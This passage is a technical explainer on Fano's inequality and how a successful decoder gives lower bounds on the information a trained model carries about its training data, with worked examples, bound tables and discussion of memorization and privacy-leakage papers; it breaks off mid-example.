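# Fano's inequality and lower bounds on the information a learned model carries

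## What does Fano's inequality say, and what counts as information leakage?

Fano's inequality is a theorem of information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and communication in bits. It relates the probability of guessing a hidden value wrongly to the uncertainty that remains about that value after the guesser sees the evidence. If much uncertainty remains, no method of guessing can be right very often.

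Robert Fano, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, derived the inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a graduate seminar. Scarlett and Cevher's *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) cites his 1952 class notes for MIT course 6.574 as the source. Fano later included the result in his 1961 textbook, *Transmission of Information*. Communication engineers used the inequality to show that nobody can send messages reliably over a noisy line above a certain rate. Statisticians later used it to show how much data an estimation problem needs.

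Conversely, if someone guesses the hidden value correctly most of the time, Fano's inequality implies that little uncertainty remains, so the evidence must have contained information about the value. If the evidence is a machine-learning model and the hidden value is something in its training data, such as a password, then guessing it this reliably proves that the model carries information about the data.

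### A learning algorithm as a noisy channel

A learning algorithm takes training data S and produces a model M. For example, S might be a set of emails and M the numerical weights of a neural network. Chance usually plays a part, since many training procedures start from random weights, shuffle the examples or add noise. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat such an algorithm as a channel, which in information theory means anything that takes an input and returns a random output whose distribution depends on the input. A telephone line with static is another example. An algorithm that uses no randomness is a channel without noise.

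The hidden variable, V, is whatever someone would like to recover. Suppose a bank customer picks a four-digit PIN at random and mentions it in an email. The email ends up in S, training turns S into M, and somebody who gets hold of M tries to guess the PIN. Call the guess G, and call the rule that produces it the decoder. The story forms a chain:

V → S → M → G

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The PIN affects the model only through the data, and the data affect the guess only through the model. Within that limit, the decoder may use full knowledge of the training algorithm and of how people choose PINs, its own random coin flips, and unlimited computing time. But if the person guessing has also read the customer's email, the assumption fails, and a correct guess doesn't prove anything about the model.

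V can be a secret string, an entire training example, or a single bit indicating whether a particular person's record was in S.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The entropy of V is the average uncertainty about V before anyone sees the model:

H(V) = Σ P(v) · log(1/P(v))

The sum runs over the possible values v, and the logarithm has base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. A uniformly random PIN has an entropy of log 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain entropy with a game of twenty questions. A hidden letter is *a* with probability 1/2, *b* with probability 1/4, and *c* or *d* with probability 1/8 each. Asking "is it *a*?", then "is it *b*?", then "is it *c*?" takes 1.75 questions on average, and the entropy is exactly 1.75 bits. In general, the best strategy needs between H(V) and H(V) + 1 yes-or-no questions on average. A variable with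 k possible values has an entropy of at most log k, reached only when all the values are equally likely.

For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the formula becomes the binary entropy:

h(p) = p · log(1/p) + (1 − p) · log(1/(1 − p))

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Conditional entropy, H(V|M), is the average uncertainty about V that remains after someone has seen the model. It is the entropy of V given M = m, averaged over all possible models m, with each weighted by its probability. For example, if V is one fair bit, and training copies it into the model but flips it one time in ten, then anyone who reads the stored bit knows V with 90% confidence, whichever value they read. So H(V|M) = h(0.1), or about 0.47 bits.

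The mutual information between V and M is the average fall in uncertainty:

I(V;M) = H(V) − H(V|M)

For the unreliable copy, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Claude Shannon defined the quantity, and Fano later named it. It is zero exactly when V and M are independent. It is symmetric, so the model carries as much information about the PIN as the PIN does about the model. It cannot exceed H(V), even if M consists of billions of real-valued weights.

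Observations reduce uncertainty only on average, and a particular observation can increase it. Polyanskiy and Wu give an example equivalent to flipping two fair coins and letting V be 1 if at least one lands heads and 0 otherwise. The entropy of V is 0.81 bits. If the first coin is tails, V depends only on the other coin, and the uncertainty about V rises to one bit. If the first coin is heads, V is certainly 1 and the uncertainty drops to zero. The average over the two cases is half a bit, which is lower than the initial entropy, as it must be.

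Conditional mutual information covers the case where the observer already knows something else, Z:

I(V;M|Z) = H(V|Z) − H(V|M,Z)

The conditional information I(V;M|Z) can be larger or smaller than I(V;M). Let V and Z be independent fair bits, and let M record only whether they differ. M alone doesn't help anyone guess V, so I(V;M) = 0. But M determines V for someone who knows Z, so I(V;M|Z) = 1 bit. If Z is instead a copy of M, seeing M adds nothing, so I(V;M|Z) = 0 no matter how much information M carries about V.

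### The chain rule and the data processing inequality

The chain rule splits the uncertainty about a pair into the uncertainty about one member, plus whatever uncertainty about the other is left for someone who knows the first:

H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B|A)

The first two digits of a random PIN have 6.64 bits of entropy and the last two have another 6.64, which together make the 13.3 bits of the whole. The split works in either order, and it still holds when every term is conditional on some third variable. Mutual information obeys a rule of the same form:

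I(V;M,Z) = I(V;Z) + I(V;M|Z)

For the two fair bits above, this equals 0 + 1 = 1 bit. Neither M nor Z alone gives any information about V, but together they determine it.

The data processing inequality is the formal version of the idea that nobody can create information about V by working on a copy of it. For the chain V → S → M → G,

I(V;G) ≤ I(V;M) ≤ I(S;M)

Scarlett and Cevher prove the left-hand part in a few lines. Extra evidence never raises uncertainty on average, so H(V|G) is at least H(V|G,M). The guess G comes from the model M, so it adds nothing once M is known, and H(V|G,M) = H(V|M). Hence H(V|M) ≤ H(V|G), and subtracting both from H(V) gives the result. For example, if a decoder flips the bit one time in ten after training has already flipped it one time in ten, the guess is wrong 18% of the time. The information about the bit falls from 0.53 bits in the model to 0.32 bits in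 the guess.

The right-hand part, I(V;M) ≤ I(S;M), follows from the same argument applied to the chain in reverse. It means that any information the model carries about a secret in the training data, such as the PIN, is also information about the training data as a whole.

### The inequality and its proof

Let V have k possible values, let the decoder always name one of them, and let p be the probability that it names the wrong one. Fano's inequality is

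H(V|M) ≤ h(p) + p · log(k − 1)

For the PIN, k is 10,000. If the decoder is wrong one time in ten, the right-hand side is 0.47 + 0.1 × 13.3, or about 1.8 bits. The PIN had 13.3 bits of uncertainty to begin with, and at most about 1.8 remain given the model, so the model carries at least about 11.5 bits of information about it.

The standard proof uses one extra variable. Let E be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. Since E equals 1 with probability p, its entropy is h(p). Now consider someone who has seen the guess but not the model, and apply the chain rule to the pair (V,E) in both orders:

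H(V,E|G) = H(V|G) + H(E|V,G)

H(V,E|G) = H(E|G) + H(V|E,G)

The term H(E|V,G) is zero, because anyone who knows both the true value and the guess knows whether they match. Setting the two lines equal therefore gives

H(V|G) = H(E|G) + H(V|E,G)

Both terms on the right have simple upper limits. Seeing the guess cannot raise the average uncertainty about E, so H(E|G) ≤ H(E) = h(p). For H(V|E,G), take the two values of E separately. With probability 1 − p the guess is right, V equals G, and no uncertainty is left. With probability p the guess is wrong, and V is one of the k − 1 other values, which leaves at most log(k − 1) bits. The average over both cases is at most p · log(k − 1). Together,

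H(V|G) ≤ h(p) + p · log(k − 1)

Data processing finishes the argument, since H(V|M) ≤ H(V|G).

The two terms bound the information in the answers to two questions. Someone who has the guess and wants the true value can first ask whether the guess is right, and the answer carries at most h(p) bits. They need to ask which of the other k − 1 values is correct only when the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction p of the time.

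If a decoder is perfect, p = 0, the right-hand side is zero, and the model determines V. A decoder that ignores the model and names a PIN at random has p = 0.9999. The right-hand side then equals log 10,000, the PIN's original entropy, so guessing at chance level doesn't show that the model carries any information about V. As p rises further, the bound falls again, because a decoder that is always wrong rules out one value with each guess. When V is a single bit, ruling out one value leaves only the correct one, so such a decoder is as informative as a perfect one.

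The inequality can hold with equality. For the bit that training flips one time in ten, k − 1 = 1 and the logarithm is zero, so the bound is h(0.1), which is the conditional entropy computed earlier. With more than two possible values, equality requires that, when the guess is wrong, all the other values are equally likely to be the true one. Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. For example, someone who misreads a PIN probably gets three digits right, so the true uncertainty is lower than the bound.

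Polyanskiy and Wu prove the same theorem by comparing the actual experiment with an imaginary one in which V is uniform and independent of the model, so every decoder succeeds with probability exactly 1/k. If the two experiments are statistically close, the decoder's success rate cannot differ much between them. This proof is less elementary, but Scarlett and Cevher point out that most later generalizations of Fano's inequality start from it.

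### Leakage is an average

Information leakage here means mutual information, either I(V;M) for leakage about a hidden variable or I(S;M) for leakage about the training data as a whole. Some other measures are stricter. In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) study algorithms for which I(S;M) stays below d bits for every data distribution in the class of problems the algorithm is meant to learn. They point out that this bound is also a privacy guarantee, since it limits what the algorithm reveals about potentially sensitive data.

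How much information a model leaks depends on what is treated as random, as an example from Bassily and colleagues shows. A point function labels one item in a large domain positive and every other item negative. They describe an algorithm that learns point functions and leaks at most 2 bits, however large the domain. This is possible because they fix the data distribution before measuring leakage, and the distribution already determines which item can appear with a positive label. Only the randomness of the sample counts towards the 2 bits. If the positive item, V, is instead drawn uniformly at random from a million items, a model that identifies it correctly carries about 20 bits about V. Xu and Raginsky note more generally that I(S;M) depends on the data distribution as well as on the algorithm.

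Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard the leaked information is to recover. If training stores the PIN under a fixed one-to-one scrambling, the leakage is still the full 13.3 bits, even if undoing the scrambling would take years.

The most important restriction is that leakage is an average over random draws of the secret, the rest of the data and the training run, so it describes a training procedure rather than any one model the procedure produces. If a procedure writes the PIN into the model in plain, labelled text one time in a hundred and otherwise discards it, the leakage is a hundredth of 13.3 bits, or 0.13 bits. This average is small, but anyone can read the PIN of one customer in a hundred.

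The definition fails for a single fixed model produced by one training run on one dataset. Neither the model nor the dataset is random, and the mutual information between two constants is zero, even if the model prints the customer's PIN on request. Entropy can't be measured from one dataset and one trained model, so *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a particular string, which involves no probabilities. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) describes this as a move from distributions to individual instances, away from a 2021 definition by Brown and colleagues that equated memorization with the mutual information between training data and trained model.

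The alternative is to keep the averages and supply the randomness. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It treats the learned model as random because a fresh draw of the dataset would have produced a different one. Fano's inequality also needs this kind of randomness. Somebody has to draw the PIN at random before training, and the error probability p is the decoder's error rate over many such draws. A single correct guess is weak evidence about p, since a decoder that is wrong half the time still has an even chance of making one.

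## How does a successful decoder prove that a learned model carries information?

The proof uses a thought experiment in which someone draws a secret at random, puts it into the training data, trains a model, and then tries to recover the secret from the model alone. The secret doesn't have to exist in any real dataset, but the learner's accuracy guarantee has to cover data that contain it.

The argument has six steps. As an example, take a teacher who writes a true-or-false quiz with ten questions.

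1. Choose the hidden variable V and its distribution. The teacher flips a coin to decide each answer, which gives 1,024 equally likely answer keys. So H(V) = log 1,024 = 10 bits.
2. Let V shape the training data S. The teacher adds the ten questions and their answers to the training data, alongside any amount of other text.
3. Use the learner's accuracy guarantee to build a decoder. Suppose the guarantee is that the trained model answers a randomly chosen quiz question wrongly at most 1% of the time, averaged over answer keys and training runs. The decoder puts all ten questions to the model and writes down the answers as its guess at the key.
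4. Bound the decoder's error probability p. The guess is wrong if any of the ten answers is wrong. The model gets at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 questions wrong on average, so the chance that it gets at least one wrong is no more than 10%.
5. Rearrange Fano's inequality. Since I(V;M) = H(V) − H(V|M), the upper limit on H(V|M) becomes a lower limit on the information:

   I(V;M) ≥ H(V) − h(p) − p · log(k − 1)

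For the quiz, the lower bound on the information I(V;M) that the model M carries about the hidden variable V is 10 − 0.47 − 1.00 = 8.53 bits. By the data processing inequality, I(S;M) ≥ I(V;M), where S is the training data, so the model also carries at least 8.53 bits about its training data.

The result doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a decision tree and a lookup table. General knowledge can't help the algorithm meet the guarantee, because coin flips decided the answers.

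The result also limits how small the model can be. A file of n bits carries at most n bits of information about anything, so a model that meets the guarantee needs at least nine bits of storage. Scarlett and Cevher do a similar calculation for someone who has to identify one of k hypotheses from yes-or-no observations. With k = 1,024 and a 10% error rate, their formula requires eight observations. It gives eight and not nine because they use a simpler, slightly weaker form of the inequality, which holds when V is uniform:

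I(V;M) ≥ (1 − p) · log k − 1

### The bound at different error rates

The simpler form replaces h(p) with its largest value, 1 bit, and k − 1 with k. For the quiz, the two forms compare as follows:

| Error probability p | Full bound (bits) | Simpler bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 1% | 9.82 | 8.90 |
| 10% | 8.53 | 8.00 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.0000004 | −0.99 |

A decoder that is wrong half the time still proves that the model carries at least 4 bits, because blind guessing would find the right key only once in 1,024 attempts. At 99.9% error, the decoder is right once in 1,000 attempts, barely better than chance, so the bound is almost zero. The simpler form is only slightly weaker than the full form when k is large and errors are moderate. For a single bit, its right-hand side becomes −p, which makes it useless, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full form.

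*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) uses the zero-error case to study how well the patch around one pixel of a noisy image identifies the underlying training image. It defines memorization as an error probability close to zero. The mutual information between the patch and the training image is then at least the entire entropy of the training image. The noisy patch takes the place of M here, so the bound applies to an observation during image generation and not directly to the network's weights.

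Proofs rarely establish p exactly. The quiz argument showed only that p is at most 10%, and then used 10% in the formula. This is safe because the amount subtracted, h(p) + p · log(k − 1), increases with p until p reaches 1 − 1/k. Its slope is

log[(1 − p)(k − 1)/p]

which is positive as long as p is below 1 − 1/k. If the decoder's true error is 4%, say, the true subtraction is smaller than the one at 10%, and the model still carries at least 8.53 bits. For the quiz, 1 − 1/k is about 99.902%, the error rate of blind guessing, and there the bound reaches zero.

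Above that point, an upper limit on p doesn't prove that the model carries any information. Suppose V is a fair bit, and we know only that the decoder errs at most 90% of the time. Putting p = 0.9 into the formula gives 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 bits. But a decoder that ignores the model and flips a coin errs 50% of the time, which is also within the limit, so the model could carry no information about V. To claim the 0.53 bits, we would have to know that the error rate is actually 90%.

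### From accuracy to a decoder

In a real proof, most of the effort goes into building the decoder and bounding its error. This was easy in the quiz because each correct answer is one bit of the key.

When a learner outputs numbers instead of answering questions, the decoder can choose the candidate nearest to the output. Scarlett and Cevher give an example in which the unknown is a list of numbers that are all zero except one, which is either +ε or −ε. With 512 entries there are 1,024 possible lists, as many as there are quiz keys. Any two of them are at least √2 · ε apart. If the learner's estimate is within half that distance of the true list, the true list is the nearest candidate and the decoder chooses correctly. The decoder's probability of error is therefore no greater than the probability that the estimate is more than half that distance from the true list.

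*Information Limits of Low-Rank Approximation Certification* (2026) starts from another kind of guarantee, for a procedure that queries an unknown matrix and accepts or rejects proposed approximations to it. One of k labels, picked at random, determines how the matrix is drawn. If the procedure accepts exactly one candidate, the decoder names it. Otherwise, the decoder makes a fixed guess. The proof needs the procedure to accept the right candidate and reject all the wrong ones, because the decoder could learn nothing from a procedure that accepted everything. The decoder's error is at most the procedure's permitted failure rate plus the small probability of a separate bad event in the construction.

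An accuracy guarantee can also be useful even when it looks weak. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, study a task in which even the best learner is often wrong. In its simplest version, the training data contain a random-length prefix of a random bit string. At test time, the model sees another random-length prefix of the same string and must predict the next bit. About half the time, that bit lies beyond the end of the training prefix, so any learner has to guess, and half of those guesses are wrong. The lowest achievable error rate is therefore about 25%.

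Suppose a learner has an error rate of 26%, one percentage point above the best learner's. It can't do worse than the best learner on the half of the tests where everyone has to guess, so the extra point must come from the other half, where it errs at most 2% of the time. In that half, the requested bit is in the training example, so predicting it correctly means recovering a bit of the training data. The decoder's error probability p is therefore 2%, not 26%, and by Fano's inequality at most h(0.02) = 0.14 bits of uncertainty about a single bit remain. Brown and colleagues then add up this kind of result over whole training examples.

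### One working decoder is enough

The decoder may take unlimited computing time, so a proof can use one that nobody could ever run. For the quiz, the decoder could simulate training on each of the 1,024 possible keys and choose the key most likely to have produced the model. For a random 256-bit encryption key, the same method would need 2^256 sets of simulations, more than any physical computer could run, but the inequality would still hold.

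A model may contain information that is impractical to extract, as with the scrambled PIN. Brown and colleagues note that their lower bounds don't directly settle whether an efficient attacker could recover the training data.

A lower bound needs only one decoder, and it doesn't have to be a good one. The best decoder outputs the most probable value of V given the model. Any other decoder makes at least as many errors. Its lower bound on the number of bits is still valid, but is no higher than the best decoder's as long as it does no worse than chance.

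*Beyond Homophily* (2026) uses this argument in its study of attacks that reconstruct a hidden graph (a network of links) from a trained model. Part of the proof bounds the information that the model's internal representation of the reconstructed graph carries about its representation of the true graph. The decoder simply takes the reconstructed representation as its guess at the true one. According to the paper, a better-designed decoder might give a tighter bound, but this one is valid and suffices for the theorem.

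A decoder's failure does not prove that the model carries little information. Suppose training leaves the model with every quiz answer inverted. The decoder that copies the answers then gets the key wrong every time, so p = 1 and Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.0014 bits. Yet the model carries all 10 bits, because a decoder that inverts each answer recovers the key perfectly. Brown and colleagues apply the same reasoning to single bits when they assume an error of at most one half, since anyone with a worse predictor could reverse its answers.

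Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, prompts that assign a word to a key, followed by 512 tokens of filler and a competing assignment, and then asked for the original word. There were about 50 candidate words. The model's accuracy was 0.0% over 800 trials. But a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, found the right word in 39% of the trials where the model had picked a wrong candidate, compared with about 2% by chance. The hidden variable was in the prompt rather than the training data, but the same reasoning applies. Using the model's own answers as the decoder would have missed information that its activations carried.

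High error makes the minimum guaranteed by Fano's inequality small, but the true amount of information in the model's output can be anything up to H(V). In the inverted quiz, the answers are always wrong, yet they carry all 10 bits. In the same paper, Karim and colleagues incorrectly interpret their version of the inequality to mean that high error implies low information in the output.

This matters when people use failed attacks as evidence of privacy. Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, built a system that removes personal details from text before it leaves a user's device. A language model on the device then tries to guess the removed details. If it succeeds 5% of the time for an attribute with 100 equally likely values, the lower bound on leakage is about 0.06 bits, out of a possible 6.64. This low bound isn't evidence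 of safety, because a stronger attacker may succeed where the local model failed. Hu and colleagues state that their bounds can certify leakage but never safety. For safety they rely on calibration against stronger attackers, a fixed rule that deletes declared identifiers, and human review.

### Errors in the setup

The formula attributes everything the decoder gets right to the model, so the bound is invalid if the decoder can also see the training data, as with the person who had read the customer's email. This mistake isn't always obvious. For example, a chatbot that searches a document store while answering might find the key in the original training files. Counting the document store as part of M fixes this, as does turning off the search.

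Random numbers from the training run can cause the same problem. Suppose training draws a random string R of ten bits, inverts the quiz answers wherever R has a 1, stores the result in the model, and discards R. As with the two fair bits in the earlier example, I(V;M) is zero, but a decoder that knows R recovers the answers every time. The decoder's success proves only that I(V;M|R) is 10 bits, so a bound that relies on the learner's random numbers has to be conditional on them.

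Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, had to avoid a similar leak when measuring how much information two generated programs share. The measurement uses a language model to convert each program into a list of numbers. Tai gives the model the program without the prompt that produced it, because numbers computed from both would carry information directly from the prompt and break the chain that the data processing inequality requires. The reasoning is sound, but a comparison on 20 problems gave it little empirical support. Estimates that included the prompt exceeded the theoretical limit for two of five kinds of prompt change, but two of the three methods that left it out did so for more, one for three kinds and the other for four. Estimation error was evidently larger than the effect of including the prompt.

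Side information is harmless if the proof accounts for it. Let Z be whatever the decoder knows besides the model. The inequality becomes

I(V;M|Z) ≥ H(V|Z) − h(p) − p · log(k − 1)

where k can be the number of values that remain possible given Z, if this number is always the same. Suppose the teacher has already posted the first seven answers on the classroom wall. Eight keys remain, so H(V|Z) is 3 bits, and a decoder with 10% error proves 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits. Someone who forgot about the wall would claim 8.53 bits. This would be false for a model that stores only the last three answers, which carries 3 bits and is enough for perfect decoding.

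The decoder in *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) receives a second variable alongside the main signal, and the proof correctly conditions both the remaining uncertainty and the mutual information on that variable. *Beyond Homophily* and the paper by Hu and colleagues likewise condition on what the attacker already knows.

Conditioning on Z leaves the uncertainty in V unchanged when Z is independent of V, as the wording of the quiz questions is. In the task that Brown and colleagues study, the test prompt contains the earlier bits of the string, but the next bit is a separate coin flip, so it still has one bit of uncertainty. Scarlett and Cevher warn about the case where somebody chooses each measurement after seeing earlier results. Those results depend on V, so V may no longer be uniform given the choice of measurements. A decoder can still choose its questions to a model this way, because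 the whole exchange depends on V only through the model. The original bound holds as long as the proof doesn't condition on the questions.

Selecting trials by their outcome can also change the distribution of V. With 256 tokens of filler, Karim and colleagues' probe was right on 74% of the trials that the model got wrong, which would give about 3.3 bits in the formula. They decline to call this a formal bound, because the candidate words may not be equally likely in those trials.

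Finally, p has to be the probability of guessing a defined variable wrongly, and a reported accuracy often measures something else. For example, researchers usually score code-writing models by pass@1, the share of problems for which the first program the model writes passes a set of tests. If V is the reference solution, a 90% pass rate doesn't imply a 10% error probability, because many different programs pass the same tests, and a passing program needn't match the reference solution or allow anyone to reconstruct it. Applying Fano's inequality would require a specified decoder for the exact reference program and an error event that counts every mismatch. Tai explains that this is why the paper's basic theorem uses only the data processing inequality and the fact that mutual information can't exceed entropy, rather than Fano's inequality.

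A later theorem in the same paper does use Fano's inequality, after Tai defines a suitable variable, V. For HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, V is the pattern of output types and signs in up to three worked examples in the prompt. V has 34 patterns and an entropy of 3.16 bits. The theorem gives a lower bound on the information that an original prompt and an altered version of it still share after a filter has cleaned both. A decoder has to recover V from each cleaned prompt with an error below 1 − 1/34, and the bound is the entropy of V minus one Fano term for each prompt. If both errors are at most 10%, each Fano term is at most about 0.97 bits, so the two cleaned prompts share at least 3.16 − 2 × 0.97, or about 1.2 bits.

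Tai's experiments also show how far a pass rate can diverge from p. When a filter deleted the worked examples from the prompts, the pass rate of CodeLlama, one of the tested models, fell by only 1.8 percentage points, but the error in decoding the pattern was 46%.

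## What does the entropy of the hidden variable contribute to the bound?

The bound I(V;M) ≥ H(V) − h(p) − p · log(k − 1) starts from H(V), the uncertainty about the hidden variable V before anyone sees the model M, and subtracts an amount that depends on the decoder's errors. I(V;M) cannot exceed H(V), so if the decoder is perfect, the model carries exactly H(V) bits about V. Using this bound to show that a model carries a million bits about its training data therefore requires a hidden variable with at least a million bits of entropy.

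For the quiz and the PIN, H(V) equaled log k because all k values were equally likely. When some values are more likely than others, H(V) is smaller than log k, sometimes much smaller.

### A secret that is easy to guess without the model

Suppose a bank has 1,024 possible security codes, and 99% of its customers keep the default one. The other 1,023 codes share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy of a randomly chosen customer's code is

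H(V) = h(0.01) + 0.01 · log 1,023 = 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 bits

The first term is the uncertainty about whether a customer kept the default code. The second is the uncertainty about which other code a customer has, which applies only to the 1% who changed it.

A decoder that ignores the model and always outputs the default code is wrong 1% of the time. Fano's inequality then subtracts h(0.01) + 0.01 · log 1,023 from H(V). Both quantities are 0.18 bits, so the bound is exactly zero, as it should be. Someone who started from log k = 10 bits instead of H(V) would get 9.82 bits, more than 50 times the ceiling of H(V), and would wrongly conclude that a model the decoder did not use contains almost the entire code.

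Polyanskiy and Wu prove that, in general, a guess made independently of V never gives a bound above zero if the calculation uses the true entropy. The best such guess is the most probable value, and it gives a bound of exactly zero only if all the other values are equally likely, as they are here. If the customers without the default code all had the same second code, H(V) would be only 0.08 bits, and a calculation still based on 1,024 possible codes would give a bound of −0.10 bits, which is true but useless. Counting only the two codes in use would raise the bound to zero.

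In *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for an information theory course, Xie describes 2^H(V) as the effective number of values of V. This number is 1,024 for a uniformly random code and about 1.13 for the bank's codes.

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) measures an attack's success relative to the best blind guess. The attacker tries to infer an unknown attribute of one training record, knowing the trained model, all the other records and how likely each value of the attribute is. The attacker's advantage is the success rate minus that of the best blind guess, divided by the largest possible value of this difference. An attacker who gets 99% of the bank's codes right has an advantage of zero, and one who gets 99.5% right has an advantage of one half. For the second attacker, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound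 of 0.085 bits, a little under half of the 0.18 bits available.

Guo and colleagues mainly use the inequality in the opposite direction, to turn a limit on leakage into a limit on the attacker's success. They point out that H(V) depends only on the probabilities of the secret's values, so the training procedure can control only I(V;M). Suppose a procedure leaks at most 5 bits about a secret. If the secret has 32 equally likely values, 5 bits may be enough to identify it every time. If it is a random ten-digit number, with 33.2 bits of entropy, Fano's inequality limits the attacker to a success rate of about 17%. Guo and colleagues conclude that when a secret has many possible values, even a fairly weak guarantee of differential privacy can prevent exact reconstruction. (Differential privacy limits how much changing one training record can change the distribution of models.)

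Secrets with a few popular values and a great many rare ones cause a different difficulty. Suppose half of all users choose a password from 16 popular six-letter words, each equally likely, and the other half let software generate eight random characters from an alphabet of 32. A generated password has 40 bits of entropy, so

H(V) = 1 + ½ · 4 + ½ · 40 = 23 bits

A decoder that finds the right password 40% of the time is getting information from the model, since the best blind guess succeeds only 3% of the time. But the usual lower bound on that information is 23 − 0.97 − 0.6 × 40, or about −2 bits, because the formula allows for 40 bits of uncertainty after every wrong guess.

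Han and Verdú (1994), in *Generalizing the Fano Inequality*, showed that log k can be replaced by log(1/q), where q is the probability of the most likely value. Polyanskiy and Wu give a version that doesn't involve k at all:

I(V;M) ≥ (1 − p) · log(1/q) − h(p)

The most likely password has a probability of 1/32, so the new form gives 0.4 × 5 − 0.97, or about 1 bit. The usual form is better for a decoder that is wrong 10% of the time, where it gives 18.5 bits and the new form gives 4.0. Both bounds are valid, so a proof can use whichever is larger.

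### Choosing the hidden variable

Whoever writes the proof chooses V. Choosing a V with more entropy raises the maximum possible bound, but usually makes V harder to decode. In the quiz example, suppose the learner answers a random question wrongly at most 1% of the time, and the teacher can vary the number of questions. Each question adds one bit to H(V) and up to one percentage point to the probability that the decoder gets at least one answer wrong.

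| Questions | H(V) (bits) | Highest possible p | Guaranteed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 8.53 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 24.00 |
| 90 | 90 | 90% | 8.53 |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |

With 100 questions, the model could get exactly one answer wrong every time. The decoder would then never output the right key, and the proof would fail even though 99 answers were correct. Decoding the answers one at a time avoids this.

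A coarser variable can also strengthen the bound. Guo and colleagues suggest grouping ages into ranges, because counting only exact guesses treats an answer of 50 as a complete failure when the true age is 49. Suppose a person's age is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, and the model reveals only the decade. If V is the exact age, the decoder is wrong 90% of the time, and the bound is 6.64 − 0.47 − 5.97, or about 0.2 bits. If V is the decade, the decoder is always right, and the bound is log 10 = 3.3 bits. The age determines the decade, so by the data processing inequality the model carries at least 3.3 bits about the age too. But if V were only whether the person is under 50, the bound could never exceed one bit.

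Proofs generally use a uniform V when they can. For a given number of values, a uniform variable has the most entropy and is the hardest to guess without other information. Its entropy is also easy to calculate, even after part of V is known, as with the random strings in the prediction task of Brown and colleagues. If the strings were ordinary English text, the earlier letters would often reveal the next one, and the proof would have to estimate the remaining uncertainty.

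A proof can choose a uniform V if the learner is guaranteed to be accurate for every possible answer key, because the learner is then also accurate on average over keys that the teacher picks by flipping coins. If the guarantee is only an average over keys in which each answer is "true" with probability 0.9, the proof has to use that distribution. Ten such answers have 4.7 bits of entropy, not 10, and someone who answers "true" to everything gets the whole key right 35% of the time.

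### Making continuous quantities finite

The usual form of Fano's inequality needs a finite number of values, but many quantities of interest, such as a patient's weight, are continuous. Entropy has a continuous version, but it can't serve as the starting amount. Scarlett (2024), in *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, notes that it can be negative and that relabelling the values changes it. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and ½ has a continuous entropy of −1 bit, and converting a length from metres to centimetres adds 6.6 bits without making the length any less certain.

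Mutual information doesn't have these problems, so a proof can replace the quantity with a version that takes finitely many values and bound the information about that version. The data processing inequality then gives the same lower bound for the original quantity.

One way to do this is quantization, which means dividing the range into bins and letting V be the bin that contains the number. If the number is uniform between 0 and 1, fifty equal bins give V an entropy of 5.6 bits. However, an accurate estimate can still fall in the wrong bin when the number is near an edge. An estimate that is always 0.01 too high does so about half the time, which lowers the bound to 1.8 bits. Wider bins make these errors less frequent but also reduce the entropy.

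The other way is to allow only certain well-separated values and let the decoder choose the one nearest the estimate, as in the earlier example with lists of numbers. Fifty evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 are slightly more than 0.02 apart, so an estimate always within 0.01 of the true value proves the full 5.6 bits. An estimate ten times as accurate allows 500 values and proves 9.0 bits.

Quantization keeps the original distribution, but using a set of separated values replaces it with a new one, which the learner's guarantee must also cover. Minimax proofs can use such sets because a worst-case guarantee covers the new distribution. A guarantee that holds only on average over all numbers between 0 and 1 is not enough, since the learner could fail on those 50 values without affecting the average. Scarlett and Cevher note that average-case problems with continuous quantities usually need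 more advanced methods. *An information diffusion Fano inequality* (2015) gives one that applies directly to continuous variables and lets the user specify which reconstructions are close enough to count as correct.

Choosing a good set is harder when the unknown is a long list of numbers or a function. Scarlett and Cevher describe three conflicting aims for minimax proofs, which must also show that the data reveal little about V. The set should have many members, they should be similar enough that the data hardly distinguish them, and they should be far enough apart that an accurate estimate identifies the right one.

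### What someone who knows the distribution can still learn

So far, H(V) has measured the uncertainty of someone who knows only how V was drawn. Brown and colleagues consider a better-informed observer, who knows the problem instance P but hasn't seen the training data S. P is the distribution that the training examples come from, and it is itself drawn at random from a known family. (Brown and colleagues write X for the training data.) Treating P as side information, like the answers on the classroom wall, gives

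I(V;M|P) ≥ H(V|P) − h(p) − p · log(k − 1)

The starting amount and the ceiling are now H(V|P).

Suppose a publisher flips ten coins to decide the answers to a quiz and prints many copies of the answer key, each with its own random ten-bit serial number. A learner receives one copy as its training data. The answers belong to P because they are the same on every copy, while the serial number belongs only to the sample.

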